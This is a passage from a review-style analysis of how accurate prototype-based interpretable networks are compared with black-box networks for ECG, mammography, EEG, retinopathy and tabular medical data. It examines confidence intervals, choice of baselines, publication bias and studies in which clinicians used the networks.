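| "The networks are equivalent to within M." | A margin declared and justified in the same way, and an interval entirely between −M and M |

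If the interval shows a loss and excludes zero, a paper that claims non-inferiority or equivalence should also report that the new network is less accurate. Medical journals already have a checklist for reporting such trials, *Reporting of noninferiority and equivalence randomized trials* (2006, updated in 2012).

Sethi and colleagues declared no margin, so they could use only the first two wordings, and only after calculating a paired interval. If r is 0.8, they could write that ProtoECGNet's weighted AUROC was 0.0015 lower than the 1D black box's and that the data rule out a loss of more than 0.0057. For the macro-AUROC, "no significant difference" would probably be false, and they could rule out only losses larger than about 0.02.

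## What comparisons across diagnostic tasks have found

ProtoECGNet's result on PTB-XL comes from one dataset and one team. Researchers have also compared prototype networks with black boxes on other heart recordings, mammograms, brain recordings and patient records, and found both gains and losses. None of these studies published a confidence interval for the difference between two networks or declared a margin in advance, so unless stated otherwise, the intervals for differences below are illustrations that assume a correlation of r = 0.8 between the two scores.

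### Six ECG datasets with the same backbone

The broadest comparison is in the supplement to *ProtoSSL*. Song and colleagues trained a prototype network and a black box with the same type of backbone on six ECG datasets. Both started from random weights, and the scores are averages over five runs. The table gives macro-AUROCs for the full training sets, then the difference between the networks when they were trained on subsets of that data.

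| Dataset | Prototype network | Black box | Difference | With about 4,000 recordings | With about 260 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext | 0.805 | 0.783 | +0.022 | −0.011 | +0.035 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 0.805 | 0.802 | +0.003 | −0.025 | −0.030 |
| ZZU pECG | 0.790 | 0.780 | +0.010 | −0.005 | +0.037 |
| PTB-XL | 0.900 | 0.922 | −0.022 | −0.028 | −0.097 |
| CinC Georgia | 0.862 | 0.875 | −0.013 | −0.009 | +0.038 |
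| CODE-15% | 0.962 | 0.964 | −0.002 | +0.088 | +0.100 |

When trained on all the data, the prototype network scores higher on three datasets and lower on the other three, with an average difference of −0.0003. If we treat the six datasets as a random sample of ECG tasks, the 95% interval for that average runs from −0.017 to 0.016, so an average loss of 0.01 is still possible.

The average also hides the prototype network's substantial loss of 0.022 on PTB-XL. If each network's score on that dataset has a margin of error of ±0.0095, the interval for the loss runs from 0.016 to 0.028, so the prototype network would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.02.

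The amount of training data also changes the ranking. With about 4,000 recordings, the black box led on five of the six datasets, but with about 260 it led on only two. Some of the largest differences were between two networks that both performed poorly. On CODE-15% with 256 recordings, the prototype network scored 0.673 and the black box 0.573, while ST-MEM, a black box pretrained on ECGs without diagnoses, scored 0.943.

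### Possible reasons for the mixed results

All three losses are on datasets whose labels are mostly findings that a cardiologist reads directly from the ECG. The three gains are on structural heart disease, hospital diagnoses and outcomes, and heart conditions in children. One possible reason is prototype length. Song and colleagues cut each recording into 19 overlapping one-second windows and kept only the best match for each prototype. They acknowledge that such short windows may miss rhythms that extend over several beats. But window length is probably not the full explanation, because ProtoECGNet's rhythm prototypes cover all ten seconds and its rhythm branch still scored 0.034 lower than a black box.

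The prototype network's gain on EchoNext may be partly due to a weak black-box baseline. The baseline's score barely rose when the training set grew from 16,384 recordings (0.782) to 72,475 (0.783), while the prototype network's rose from 0.781 to 0.805. The backbone design reached 0.824 after pretraining without prototypes, so it can score higher than this baseline did.

The two networks' final layers were also trained differently. Song and colleagues trained the black box's final layer together with its backbone. For the prototype network, as a last step, they froze the rest of the network and fitted a new logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights. Fitting the same regression to the black box's frozen features would show whether this step, rather than the prototypes, produced the gain.

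Tuning probably does not explain why some datasets favor prototypes. Song and colleagues weighted the four prototype terms in their loss with values that Sethi and colleagues had tuned on PTB-XL for ProtoECGNet. If those weights decided the outcome, the prototype network should have done relatively well on PTB-XL, but it fell furthest behind the baseline on that dataset.

### The gap to pretrained black boxes

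On each of the six datasets, a pretrained model was the most accurate of the four black boxes that Song and colleagues tested. On PTB-XL, the prototype network scored 0.030 below ECGFounder and 0.022 below the matched baseline.

The next table splits the loss in this way for every dataset. A positive number is a loss for the prototype network. The last column uses a prototype network that Song and colleagues pretrained and then fine-tuned (continued to train in full on the new task), instead of one trained from scratch.

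| Dataset | Best black box | Loss against matched baseline | Advantage of best black box over matched baseline | Total loss | Total loss with pretrained prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext | PCLR, 0.824 | −0.022 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | ST-MEM, 0.809 | −0.003 | 0.007 | 0.004 | −0.004 |
| ZZU pECG | ECGFounder, 0.837 | −0.010 | 0.057 | 0.047 | 0.022 |
| PTB-XL | ECGFounder, 0.930 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
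| CinC Georgia | ECGFounder, 0.915 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.032 |
| CODE-15% | ST-MEM, 0.970 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

The prototype network trained from scratch performs worse than the best black box on all six datasets, including the three where it beat its matched baseline. Pretraining closes between a third and three-quarters of the gap on five datasets. On the sixth, MIMIC-IV-ECG, where the gap was small, the pretrained network performs slightly better than the best black box.

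Picking the best of four black boxes by test score slightly exaggerates the gap. But Song and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained prototype network, while they froze the pretrained black boxes and fitted only a final layer, so fine-tuning ECGFounder as well might widen the gap.

### Breast masses: IAIA-BL and its validation

Researchers have made these comparisons for longer in medical imaging. The results from 2021 to 2024 are now dated because they come from older networks, but researchers still cite them as evidence that using prototypes does not reduce accuracy.

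*Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) introduced IAIA-BL, a prototype network for masses on mammograms. It first compares the image with 11 prototypes to classify the edge, or margin, of a mass as sharp, blurred or spiky. It then calculates the probability of cancer from a weighted sum of the three margin scores. Only the score for spiky margins, a common sign of invasive cancer, has a positive weight.

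On a test set of 78 images from 49 patients at Duke University, IAIA-BL had an average AUROC of 0.951 (0.905 to 0.996) for margins, and a black box with the same VGG-16 backbone had 0.947 (0.898 to 0.996). For cancer, IAIA-BL scored 0.84 (0.74 to 0.94) and the black box 0.87 (0.82 to 0.93). The interval for that 0.03 difference would run from about 0.035 in favor of IAIA-BL to about 0.095 in favor of the black box. The test set is too small to confirm or refute the claim that the two perform comparably.

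The baseline was not fully matched either. Barnett and colleagues trained IAIA-BL with detailed outlines that a radiologist drew on a few training images, which an ordinary VGG-16 has no built-in way to use. But they also picked the version of the margin black box with the highest test-set accuracy, which favors the black box.

Some of the same researchers later tested IAIA-BL on images from other sites in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). The test used 103 images from Emory University and 425 from iCAD, a company that sells software for reading mammograms. They also retrained VGG-16 after finding a bug in the 2021 baseline. The table includes an ordinary ProtoPNet trained on the same Duke images.

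| Task and test set | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, Duke | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Margin, Emory | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Spiky margin, iCAD | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Cancer, Duke | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Cancer, Emory | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

(For cancer at Emory, Moffett and colleagues also give IAIA-BL's AUROC as 0.84 in one passage, but the drop they calculate from Duke to Emory uses 0.74.)

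All three networks did worse on images from outside Duke. Part of the drop in margin scores may come from the labels, because one radiologist labelled all the Duke images and several labelled the others. The cancer labels are more reliable because they come from biopsies. For cancer on the Emory images, IAIA-BL scored 0.06 lower than the black box. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the interval for this difference runs from a gain of about 0.01 to a loss of about 0.13.

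The counts of correct and incorrect decisions show a clearer difference between the networks than the AUROCs do. Moffett and colleagues set each network's cut-off on the Duke images so that it missed fewer than 20% of cancers there. At Emory, both networks then detected 26 of the 27 images with cancer, but IAIA-BL wrongly flagged 65 of the 76 benign images, while VGG-16 flagged 43. The networks disagreed on at most 44 benign images, in which case IAIA-BL alone flagged 33 and VGG-16 alone flagged 11. Chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of images suggests, because the 103 images show only 58 masses. A different cut-off might reduce IAIA-BL's false alarms, at the risk of missing more cancers.

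IAIA-BL detected 398 of the 447 cancers in the iCAD images, and VGG-16 detected 312. However, only two of the 449 masses are benign, so a network that flags almost every mass as cancer would do well. The images therefore cannot show which network diagnoses cancer more accurately.

Moffett and colleagues also measured how much of the area that most influenced each prediction lay within the radiologists' boxes around the masses. For IAIA-BL, the share was at least 92% at every site, so they conclude that irrelevant background tissue does not explain the model's drop in accuracy. A prototype network can thus base its prediction on the right part of an image and still be less accurate than a black box.

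### Whole mammograms

IAIA-BL needs a radiologist to mark the mass first. In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) compared networks that read the whole mammogram, where a tumour may occupy only a small area. They trained three prototype networks with a ConvNext backbone and three black boxes, including ConvNext itself. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AUROC, in percent, over three training runs.

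| Dataset | Test images | ConvNext black box | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBIS-DDSM | 645 | 80 ± 2 | 77 ± 1 | 79 ± 1 | 75 ± 2 |
| VinDr-Mammo | 4,000 | 83 ± 0 | 79 ± 1 | 81 ± 0 | 78 ± 1 |
| CMMD | 2,002 | 84 ± 1 | 83 ± 1 | 86 ± 2 | 81 ± 1 |

ProtoPNet scored one to four points below ConvNext, and PIP-Net scored three to five points below it. BRAIxProtoPNet++ did best among the prototype networks and beat ConvNext by two points on CMMD, though that lead could easily be due to luck in training, given the spread between runs. It scored two points below ConvNext on VinDr-Mammo, a more consistent difference because both networks' scores hardly varied between runs. BRAIxProtoPNet++ also learns from an additional ordinary network, so ConvNext alone is not a fully matched baseline for it.

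The result here also depends on the measure. On F1, which combines precision and recall at a single cut-off, the best black box beat the best prototype network on all three datasets, by three, nine and two points. The nine-point gap is on VinDr-Mammo, where the networks assigned one of five levels of suspicion. ProtoPNet's F1 there had a standard deviation of 13 points between runs, compared with one point for ConvNext. Pathak and colleagues had tuned the settings mainly on CMMD and reused them on the other datasets, which may have hurt the prototype networks more than the black boxes.

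Pathak and colleagues call the prototype networks "competitive", which is fair for BRAIxProtoPNet++ on AUROC but overstated for the other two. Their comparison is stronger than most in one respect, because they were not promoting a new network. Three of them had helped create PIP-Net, yet they reported that it had the lowest AUROC of the three prototype networks on every dataset.

They also found that only 28% to 36% of the prototypes matched a marked abnormality in any of their ten closest training images. The rest often showed normal tissue, edges or black background. Even when such a network performs as well as a black box, many of its comparisons may be of little use to a radiologist.

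Bajcsi and colleagues' 2025 results on breast lesions are less favorable to ProtoPNet, which trailed ResNet-50 in accuracy by 15.3 percentage points on MIAS and four on DDSM. They also tested BagNet, which classifies an image from small patches and shows their influence as a heatmap. BagNet scored 93.3% on MIAS and 95.3% on DDSM, almost the same as ResNet-50. On these images, the loss of accuracy is specific to ProtoPNet and is not a general effect of interpretability.

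The MIAS figures may be unreliable. A fifth of the 113 lesions makes a test set of about 23, so one error changes the accuracy by more than four points. With 23 lesions, the smallest nonzero standard deviation possible over five runs is about 1.7 points, but the reported value for ResNet-50 is 0.6. The test set must therefore have held more than 23 images, possibly including altered copies of the same lesions. If copies of a lesion were in both the training and test sets, all three accuracies would be too high.

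### Brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity. Brief spikes between seizures are a sign of epilepsy, but experts often disagree about whether a spike is present. In *ProtoEEGNet*, Tang, Willard and colleagues (2023) collected 16,646 one-second EEG samples and asked eight specialists whether each contained such a spike. Their prototype network learned to predict the number of "yes" votes by comparing each sample with 108 prototypes.

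ProtoEEGNet's baseline was SpikeNet, then the most accurate network for the task. On a test set of about 2,500 samples, ProtoEEGNet had an AUROC of 0.861 (0.847 to 0.875) and SpikeNet 0.855 (0.840 to 0.868). Excluding the samples on which the specialists were most divided raised the AUROC to 0.928 for ProtoEEGNet and 0.914 for SpikeNet.

Tang and colleagues conclude that ProtoEEGNet outperforms SpikeNet. On the full test set, the interval for the gain of 0.006 would run from about −0.003 to 0.015, so the gain could be due to chance. But the interval is good support for the weaker claim that ProtoEEGNet is not noticeably worse than SpikeNet. Even if r were 0, the data would rule out a loss of more than about 0.014.

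These results are much weaker evidence about the prototype layer itself. ProtoEEGNet uses a modified SpikeNet backbone, which Tang and colleagues trained further on a larger collection that includes SpikeNet's data. They appear to have tested the original SpikeNet without further training. Retraining it on the larger collection might have improved it as much or more. They also don't report whether they kept all of a patient's samples in the same set.

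### Patient records

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, designed MEDIC, a prototype network for medical records stored as tables of age, symptoms and laboratory results. It learns to divide each measurement into three ranges and compares parts of a patient's record with parts of earlier records. One prototype for liver disease consists of a bilirubin level between 0.79 and 3.43, no enlarged liver and no spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin.

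One study compared MEDIC with four standard methods: a single decision tree, an ordinary neural network, random forest and XGBoost. The last two combine many decision trees and are strong baselines for tabular data. The study measured performance by the g-mean, the square root of the product of sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared).

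| Dataset | Patients | MEDIC | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis | 312 | 0.689 | 0.656 | 0.674 | 0.684 | 0.677 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 158 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.737 | 0.733 | 0.743 | 0.745 | 0.738 |

MEDIC came first on cirrhosis, tied for first on kidney disease and came fourth of five on diabetes. The kidney result is of little use for comparing the models, since even a single decision tree was almost perfect on that task. On diabetes, MEDIC trailed XGBoost by 0.009, and the interval for this difference would run from about 0.01 in MEDIC's favor to about 0.03 in XGBoost's.

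Karolczak and Stefanowski gave every method 100 tuning trials, which is fairer than most comparisons of this kind. MEDIC also needed some manual adjustment beforehand to keep its prototypes short. The tuning used five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data in turn. If the published scores come from the same five parts, they are all somewhat too high, especially for methods with many settings to choose from.

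Their worked example also raises doubts about the explanation. For one patient with cirrhosis, the closest prototype has a similarity of 0.864 and lists seven conditions. The patient fails at least three of them: the liver is enlarged, and the triglycerides and one liver enzyme are below the stated ranges. A doctor who reads the prototype as a description of this patient would be misled.

### How well the studies support their claims

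The table shows how the studies rate on four features of a fair comparison. A close baseline is nearly matched. A sound average uses a measure that suits the task and does not depend on a few cases or one cut-off. The table includes the ProtoECGNet study by Sethi and colleagues for reference.

| Study | Baseline | Average | Paired interval | Margin | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
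| Sethi and colleagues, ECG | Partly matched | Mixed: the two averages disagree | No | No | A small loss on macro-AUROC is likely |
| Song and colleagues, six ECG datasets | Close, except for the final layer | Fair: macro-AUROC only | No | No | The effect depends on the task, with a clear loss on PTB-XL |
| Barnett and colleagues, breast masses | Partly matched | Sound, but only 78 images | No | No | Too imprecise for a verdict |
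| Moffett and colleagues, breast masses | Partly matched, with a bug corrected | Sound at Emory, unusable for cancer at iCAD | No | No | More false alarms than the black box at Emory |
| Pathak and colleagues, mammograms | Close for ProtoPNet and PIP-Net | Good: two measures reported | No | No | A loss of a few points for most designs |
| Bajcsi and colleagues, breast lesions | Close, tuning unclear | Weak: accuracy only | No | No | A loss for ProtoPNet, of uncertain size |
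| Tang and colleagues, EEG | Weak: less training data | Sound: a single diagnosis | No | No | Little or no loss against SpikeNet as published |
| Karolczak and Stefanowski, patient records | Good: four methods, equal trials | Weak: depends on one cut-off | No | No | No clear difference |

The two columns with "No" in every row would have been the easiest to fix, because each team already had both models' predictions for the same patients.

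The choice of baseline matters most when interpreting the results. Where the backbones match closely, as in the studies by Song, Pathak, Bajcsi and their colleagues, the differences range from a gain of about 0.02 in AUROC to a loss of 15 points in accuracy. Averaging these figures into a single effect of interpretability would be wrong, because the studies use different measures and their prototype designs differ as much as their tasks.

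### Publication bias

Publication bias arises when favorable results are more likely to be published than unfavorable ones. Suppose a prototype layer truly lowers AUROC by 0.01, and chance typically moves the observed loss up or down by 0.01. If teams publish only when the observed loss is below 0.01, half of the studies will appear, with an average loss of 0.002. With test sets large enough to reduce the chance error to 0.002, the published average would be 0.008, much closer to the true loss.

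These comparisons show signs of such a bias but don't prove it. The IAIA-BL, ProtoEEGNet and MEDIC papers each tested their own network, and their headline results are small gains or ties. The larger losses come from Pathak and colleagues and from Bajcsi and colleagues, who mostly tested other people's designs. Song and colleagues used a prototype network trained from scratch as a baseline for their new pretraining method to beat, so they had no reason to make it look good, and its results are mixed. With so few studies, differences between the tasks could also explain this pattern.

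The studies are less independent than their number suggests, because Alina Barnett and Cynthia Rudin co-authored the papers on ProtoPNet, IAIA-BL, its validation and ProtoEEGNet. The validation does, however, report results unfavorable to their own network.

Reviews can add their own bias. Le and colleagues found 234 studies that use prototypes to classify medical images, but analyzed only 22 in detail. They left out preprints, workshop papers and studies that merely apply an existing design to a new organ or dataset. This makes sense in a survey of new methods, but a review of accuracy should seek out studies that apply existing designs, because their authors have less reason to show that a design works.

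Statisticians often look for publication bias by plotting each study's result against its standard error. If small studies report mostly favorable results and large ones do not, unfavorable small studies are probably missing. Nobody can draw this plot properly for prototype networks yet, because it requires the standard error of each paired difference.

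## Accuracy in clinical use and the value of the explanations

Most of these comparisons score a network working alone, usually by AUROC. In a hospital, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and two networks with the same AUROC can miss different numbers of patients at the chosen cut-off. A doctor also often sees the network's output before deciding what to do, so a slightly less accurate network could still lead to better diagnoses if its explanations help the doctor.

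### What equal AUROCs can hide

Suppose a hospital tests two networks on 100 patients who have a condition and 1,000 who don't. Network A scores 80 of the sick patients above every healthy one, and the other 20 above only half of the healthy ones. Network B scores 50 of the sick patients above every healthy one, and the other 50 above 80% of the healthy ones. The AUROCs are equal:

A: (80 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.90

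B: (50 × 1 + 50 × 0.8) / 100 = 0.90

| Specificity | False alarms | Sick patients missed by A | Sick patients missed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 75% | 250 | 20 | 0 |

At 95% specificity, B misses 30 more patients than A. A hospital that can follow up five times as many false alarms should choose B, because B then misses no patients. Researchers who claim comparable accuracy should therefore also report sensitivity at the specificity a hospital would use, with a cut-off chosen on validation data.

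*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a ResNet-50 with an interpretable network called sparse BagNet in screening for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. Like the BagNet that Bajcsi and colleagues tested, sparse BagNet judges a photograph patch by patch. It is not a prototype network, because it doesn't compare the patient to earlier ones. During training, a penalty pushes the evidence from most patches towards zero, which leaves a doctor fewer patches to check.

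| Result on 6,956 test photographs | Sparse BagNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (95% interval) | 0.904 (0.894 to 0.913) | 0.935 (0.927 to 0.943) |
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| Sensitivity | 70.9% | 76.5% |
| Specificity | 97.7% | 96.7% |

Of the 1,838 photographs that showed retinopathy, sparse BagNet missed about 535 and ResNet-50 about 432, but sparse BagNet raised about 50 fewer false alarms. Sparse BagNet's AUROC was 0.031 lower, a significant difference even by the strict test of requiring that the confidence intervals not overlap. Djoumessi and colleagues nevertheless call the two networks comparable.

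They also tested both networks, without retraining, on ten collections of photographs from elsewhere. ResNet-50 had the higher AUROC on six of them. On photographs from Paraguay, both networks had a specificity of 98.9%, but sparse BagNet detected 70.2% of the cases and ResNet-50 detected 84.0%. The AUROC gap was again 0.031, but the loss of sensitivity was more than twice as large as on the original test set. On one of the Indian collections, sparse BagNet had higher sensitivity (98.2% against 94.2%) and higher specificity than ResNet-50.

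An average can also hide a loss of accuracy for one group of patients within a hospital. If women make up a fifth of the cases, a prototype network's AUROC could be 0.05 lower than the baseline's for women and 0.0125 higher for men, and the average weighted by cases would be the same for both models. The loss would be visible only if results were reported separately for each group.

AUROC also ignores calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a network predicts a 5% risk for each patient in a group where 20% are ill, a doctor who refers only patients whose predicted risk is above 10% will refer none of them.

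The strong penalty on large weights in ProtoSSL's final layer could cause this kind of error, because it tends to pull each probability towards the label's overall frequency. High-risk patients may then get probabilities that are too low, even if the model ranks patients well by risk. A hospital can often correct this by readjusting the probabilities using data from its own patients, but that won't fix a poor ranking.

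### Clinicians and a prototype network for EEGs

To find out whether explanations improve diagnosis, researchers have to test clinicians as well as networks. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of prototypes on the kind of people who might use them, though its network is now dated.

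The network, ProtoPMed-EEG, sorts EEG recordings from intensive-care patients into six classes: seizures, four other patterns that can be harmful, and everything else. The four patterns are repeated sharp discharges and slow rhythmic waves, each on one side of the brain or both. The network has five prototypes per class. Many recordings fall between two patterns, so it also has one prototype for each of the 15 pairs of classes.

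The black-box baseline was SPaRCNet, then the most accurate network for the task. The table gives AUROCs on 35,740 test samples.

| Class | ProtoPMed-EEG | SPaRCNet |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Discharges, one side | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Discharges, both sides | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Rhythmic waves, one side | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Rhythmic waves, both sides | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Other | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Weighted average | 0.91 | 0.89 |

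The gain of 0.02 may not come from the prototypes, because ProtoPMed-EEG also had more input and more training. It takes 50 seconds of EEG as input, while SPaRCNet takes only ten, and its backbone started from SPaRCNet's trained weights and was then trained further. A matched baseline would need the same 50 seconds and the same extra training.

The gain is also less certain than it appears, because the test samples come from only 761 patients. When Barnett and colleagues resampled individual EEG samples, the prototype network had the higher weighted AUROC in all 1,000 resamples. When they resampled patients, it had the higher AUROC in 77%. They describe the gain as significant in both cases, but significance at the usual 5% level would require about 97.5% of resamples.

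The 77% may be too low. SPaRCNet's published intervals are almost identical under both methods, which suggests that Barnett and colleagues resampled patients only for their own network. A paired bootstrap might show a clearer lead.

ProtoPMed-EEG's average AUROC was 0.91 at the first hospital and 0.85 at a second. Barnett and colleagues adjusted for the different mix of patterns, so the drop probably comes from differences in the patients, the recordings or the specialists who labelled them. Without SPaRCNet's score at the second hospital, we can't tell whether the black box's AUROC would have fallen less.

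In the experiment with clinicians, eight medical professionals classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, but no EEG specialists. They worked alone in one session, and in the other they saw the network's probability for each class and a similar prototype. Their average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and each improved by 11 to 39 percentage points. With help, they took 32 seconds per sample instead of 25.

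Practice is unlikely to explain the improvement. Scores were higher with help by an average of 27 points among the five participants who started without it, and by 20 points among the three who started with it. If practice added the same amount to everyone's second session, the help added about 23.5 points. The gain could be smaller on a real ward, because Barnett and colleagues chose samples on which specialists largely agreed.

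The experiment doesn't show how much the prototypes contributed. The participants always saw the probabilities and the prototype together, so a bar chart of SPaRCNet's probabilities might have helped them just as much. One participant remarked that the network seemed worst at finding comparable EEGs.

### Ophthalmologists with and without explanations

The retinopathy study separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Six ophthalmologists, three of them co-authors of the study, judged whether photographs showed any retinopathy. They worked unaided, with sparse BagNet's prediction and confidence, or with those plus up to 12 boxes around the most suspicious patches. Each of the three conditions used 60 photographs, divided equally between healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease.

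| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate disease | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

(The accuracies for moderate disease follow from the other rows.)

The ophthalmologists made 360 decisions in each condition. They got 220 right unaided, 273 with the prediction, and 283 with both the prediction and the explanation, so the prediction accounts for 53 of the 63 extra correct decisions. If the decisions are independent, the 95% interval for the effect of adding the explanation runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of about 9.

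Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that explanations help most with difficult decisions. For mild disease, the ophthalmologists did significantly better with the explanation than alone, but they did not do significantly better with only the prediction. The 11.6-point difference between the two kinds of help was not significant (p = 0.13), so these results don't prove that the explanation was responsible for the improvement.

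The effect on speed is clearer. Ophthalmologists took about four seconds less per photograph with the explanation than with the prediction alone, a reduction of 26%. If they went through the conditions in order of increasing help, practice could account for some of the reduction.

Explanations might also help doctors notice when a network is wrong. Djoumessi and colleagues included 15 photographs per condition that sparse BagNet had misclassified, and neither kind of help had a significant effect on accuracy for these. With 90 decisions per condition, the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

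### The missing comparison with a black-box aid

Neither study gave clinicians a black-box network to work with. The retinopathy study shows what the boxes add to sparse BagNet's predictions, but a hospital that chooses sparse BagNet also gives up ResNet-50's higher sensitivity. To measure the whole trade-off, researchers would need to test three kinds of help on similar patients:

| Help | Comparison | What the difference measures |
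|---|---|---|
| Black box's predictions | Starting point | |
| Interpretable network's predictions only | With the black box's predictions | Cost of less accurate predictions |
| Interpretable network's predictions and explanations | With the same predictions alone | Benefit of the explanations |

The difference between the last row and the first is the hospital's overall gain or loss. The photographs in the retinopathy study would not suit this test. Djoumessi and colleagues chose them so that sparse BagNet was wrong on 25%, although it is normally wrong on about 9%. ResNet-50 would probably classify some of the photographs sparse BagNet got wrong correctly, and so look better than it should.

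The choice of clinicians and the type of explanation may also affect the result. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a paper on AI assistance for people who score sleep recordings, describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly. EEG specialists may therefore gain less than the eight participants in Barnett and colleagues' study.

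Prinster and colleagues (2024) found that radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image in front of them than with explanations based on prototypes. This result may not apply to ProtoECGNet, because its explanations combine the two by marking a stretch of the patient's own recording and showing a similar one.

### Whether prototypes look convincing

A prototype can help only if the doctor agrees that it shows the diagnosis and resembles the patient's recording. Song and colleagues tested this with seven final-year medical students and 20 ECGs from PTB-XL. The ECGs covered four conditions: a heart attack at the front of the heart, left bundle branch block, right bundle branch block, and early beats from the lower chambers.

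The students compared a ProtoSSL network, whose prototypes came from pretraining without diagnoses, with a supervised prototype network trained directly on PTB-XL. The students did not know which network was which.

| | ProtoSSL | Supervised network |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-AUROC on PTB-XL | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| Prototype is a good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Prototype and patient's ECG are a convincing match | 82.9% | 67.9% |

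ProtoSSL was the less accurate network but had the more convincing prototypes. All seven students accepted more of its prototypes and matches than of the other network's, so the differences of 25 and 15 percentage points both have a p-value of 0.0156, the lowest possible in this test with seven participants. However, the students often disagreed about individual cases.

Song and colleagues suggest that supervised training favors patterns that separate the diagnoses well, even if they are not typical examples. If so, hospitals may have to choose between accuracy and convincing explanations even among prototype networks. The fine-tuned version of ProtoSSL was more accurate than both, but the students did not rate its prototypes.

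Both networks had diagnosed all 20 ECGs correctly. This selection makes the comparison of explanations fairer but leaves out the cases where a doctor most needs to question the network. A convincing prototype next to a wrong diagnosis could do harm. Song and colleagues caution that the students' ratings do not measure clinical usefulness.

### Whether the explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the network used. Doctors can find an explanation convincing even if it isn't faithful. Barnett and colleagues say their EEG network's explanations have perfect fidelity, because the similarity scores on the screen are the same numbers that the final layer adds up. This is true of the last steps of the calculation, but they acknowledge that clinicians still have to work out how much the height or spacing of the waves contributed to a score.

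The highlighted region can also be narrower than the part of the input the network used, a problem that Song and colleagues point out in both ProtoECGNet and ProtoPNet. A feature's receptive field is all of the input that can influence it, and it grows with each layer of filters.

In ProtoECGNet, a match could depend on much more of the ECG than the network displays. A feature from the last layers of a standard ResNet-18 can depend on 435 consecutive measurements, or 4.35 seconds of an ECG at 100 measurements a second. Each morphology prototype spans three neighbouring features, so if ProtoECGNet's backbone keeps the standard filter widths, a match displayed as 0.94 seconds long can depend on about five seconds, or half the recording.

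Measurements near the edges of a receptive field usually have little influence, and Song and colleagues think only a narrow part of the field probably matters in practice. But a cardiologist who looks only at the highlighted stretch could miss an earlier beat that affected the score. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) described the same problem in images and proposed ways to measure and reduce it.

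ProtoSSL avoids the problem because its backbone processes each one-second window separately, so nothing outside the highlighted window can affect that match. However, such short windows miss slower rhythms.

A faithful explanation may still point to something a doctor considers irrelevant. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) compared prototypes with boxes that physicians had drawn on mammograms and images of bowel polyps. The average overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two regions cover, was 0.25. Two boxes of equal size with this overlap share 40% of their area. The standard deviation was 0.29, so the overlap varied widely between images. The network may have used tissue outside the physicians' boxes, so an explanation with low overlap can still be faithful, but it gives a doctor less reason to trust the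 diagnosis.

### The case for putting accuracy first

The opposing view is that hospitals should choose the network that performs best in careful tests, even if no one can explain its predictions. Doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials have shown that it works, although researchers still debate how it relieves pain. On this view, a clear explanation of the mistake does nothing for a patient whose heart attack was missed.

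The retinopathy results give this argument some support. Most of the improvement in the ophthalmologists' accuracy came from seeing the network's prediction, and the explanations did not measurably help them correct its errors. ResNet-50 also detected about 100 more of the 1,838 cases than sparse BagNet did. If no doctor will review the results, sparse BagNet has no benefit to offset the additional missed cases.

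The main reply is that a test measures accuracy only for the patients and hospitals it includes. ProtoPMed-EEG, for example, had a lower AUROC at a second hospital. Prototypes can also reveal some faults before a network is used on patients, such as the black background in some of Pathak and colleagues' mammography prototypes. But inspecting prototypes can't replace testing at a new hospital, as IAIA-BL's false alarms at Emory showed.

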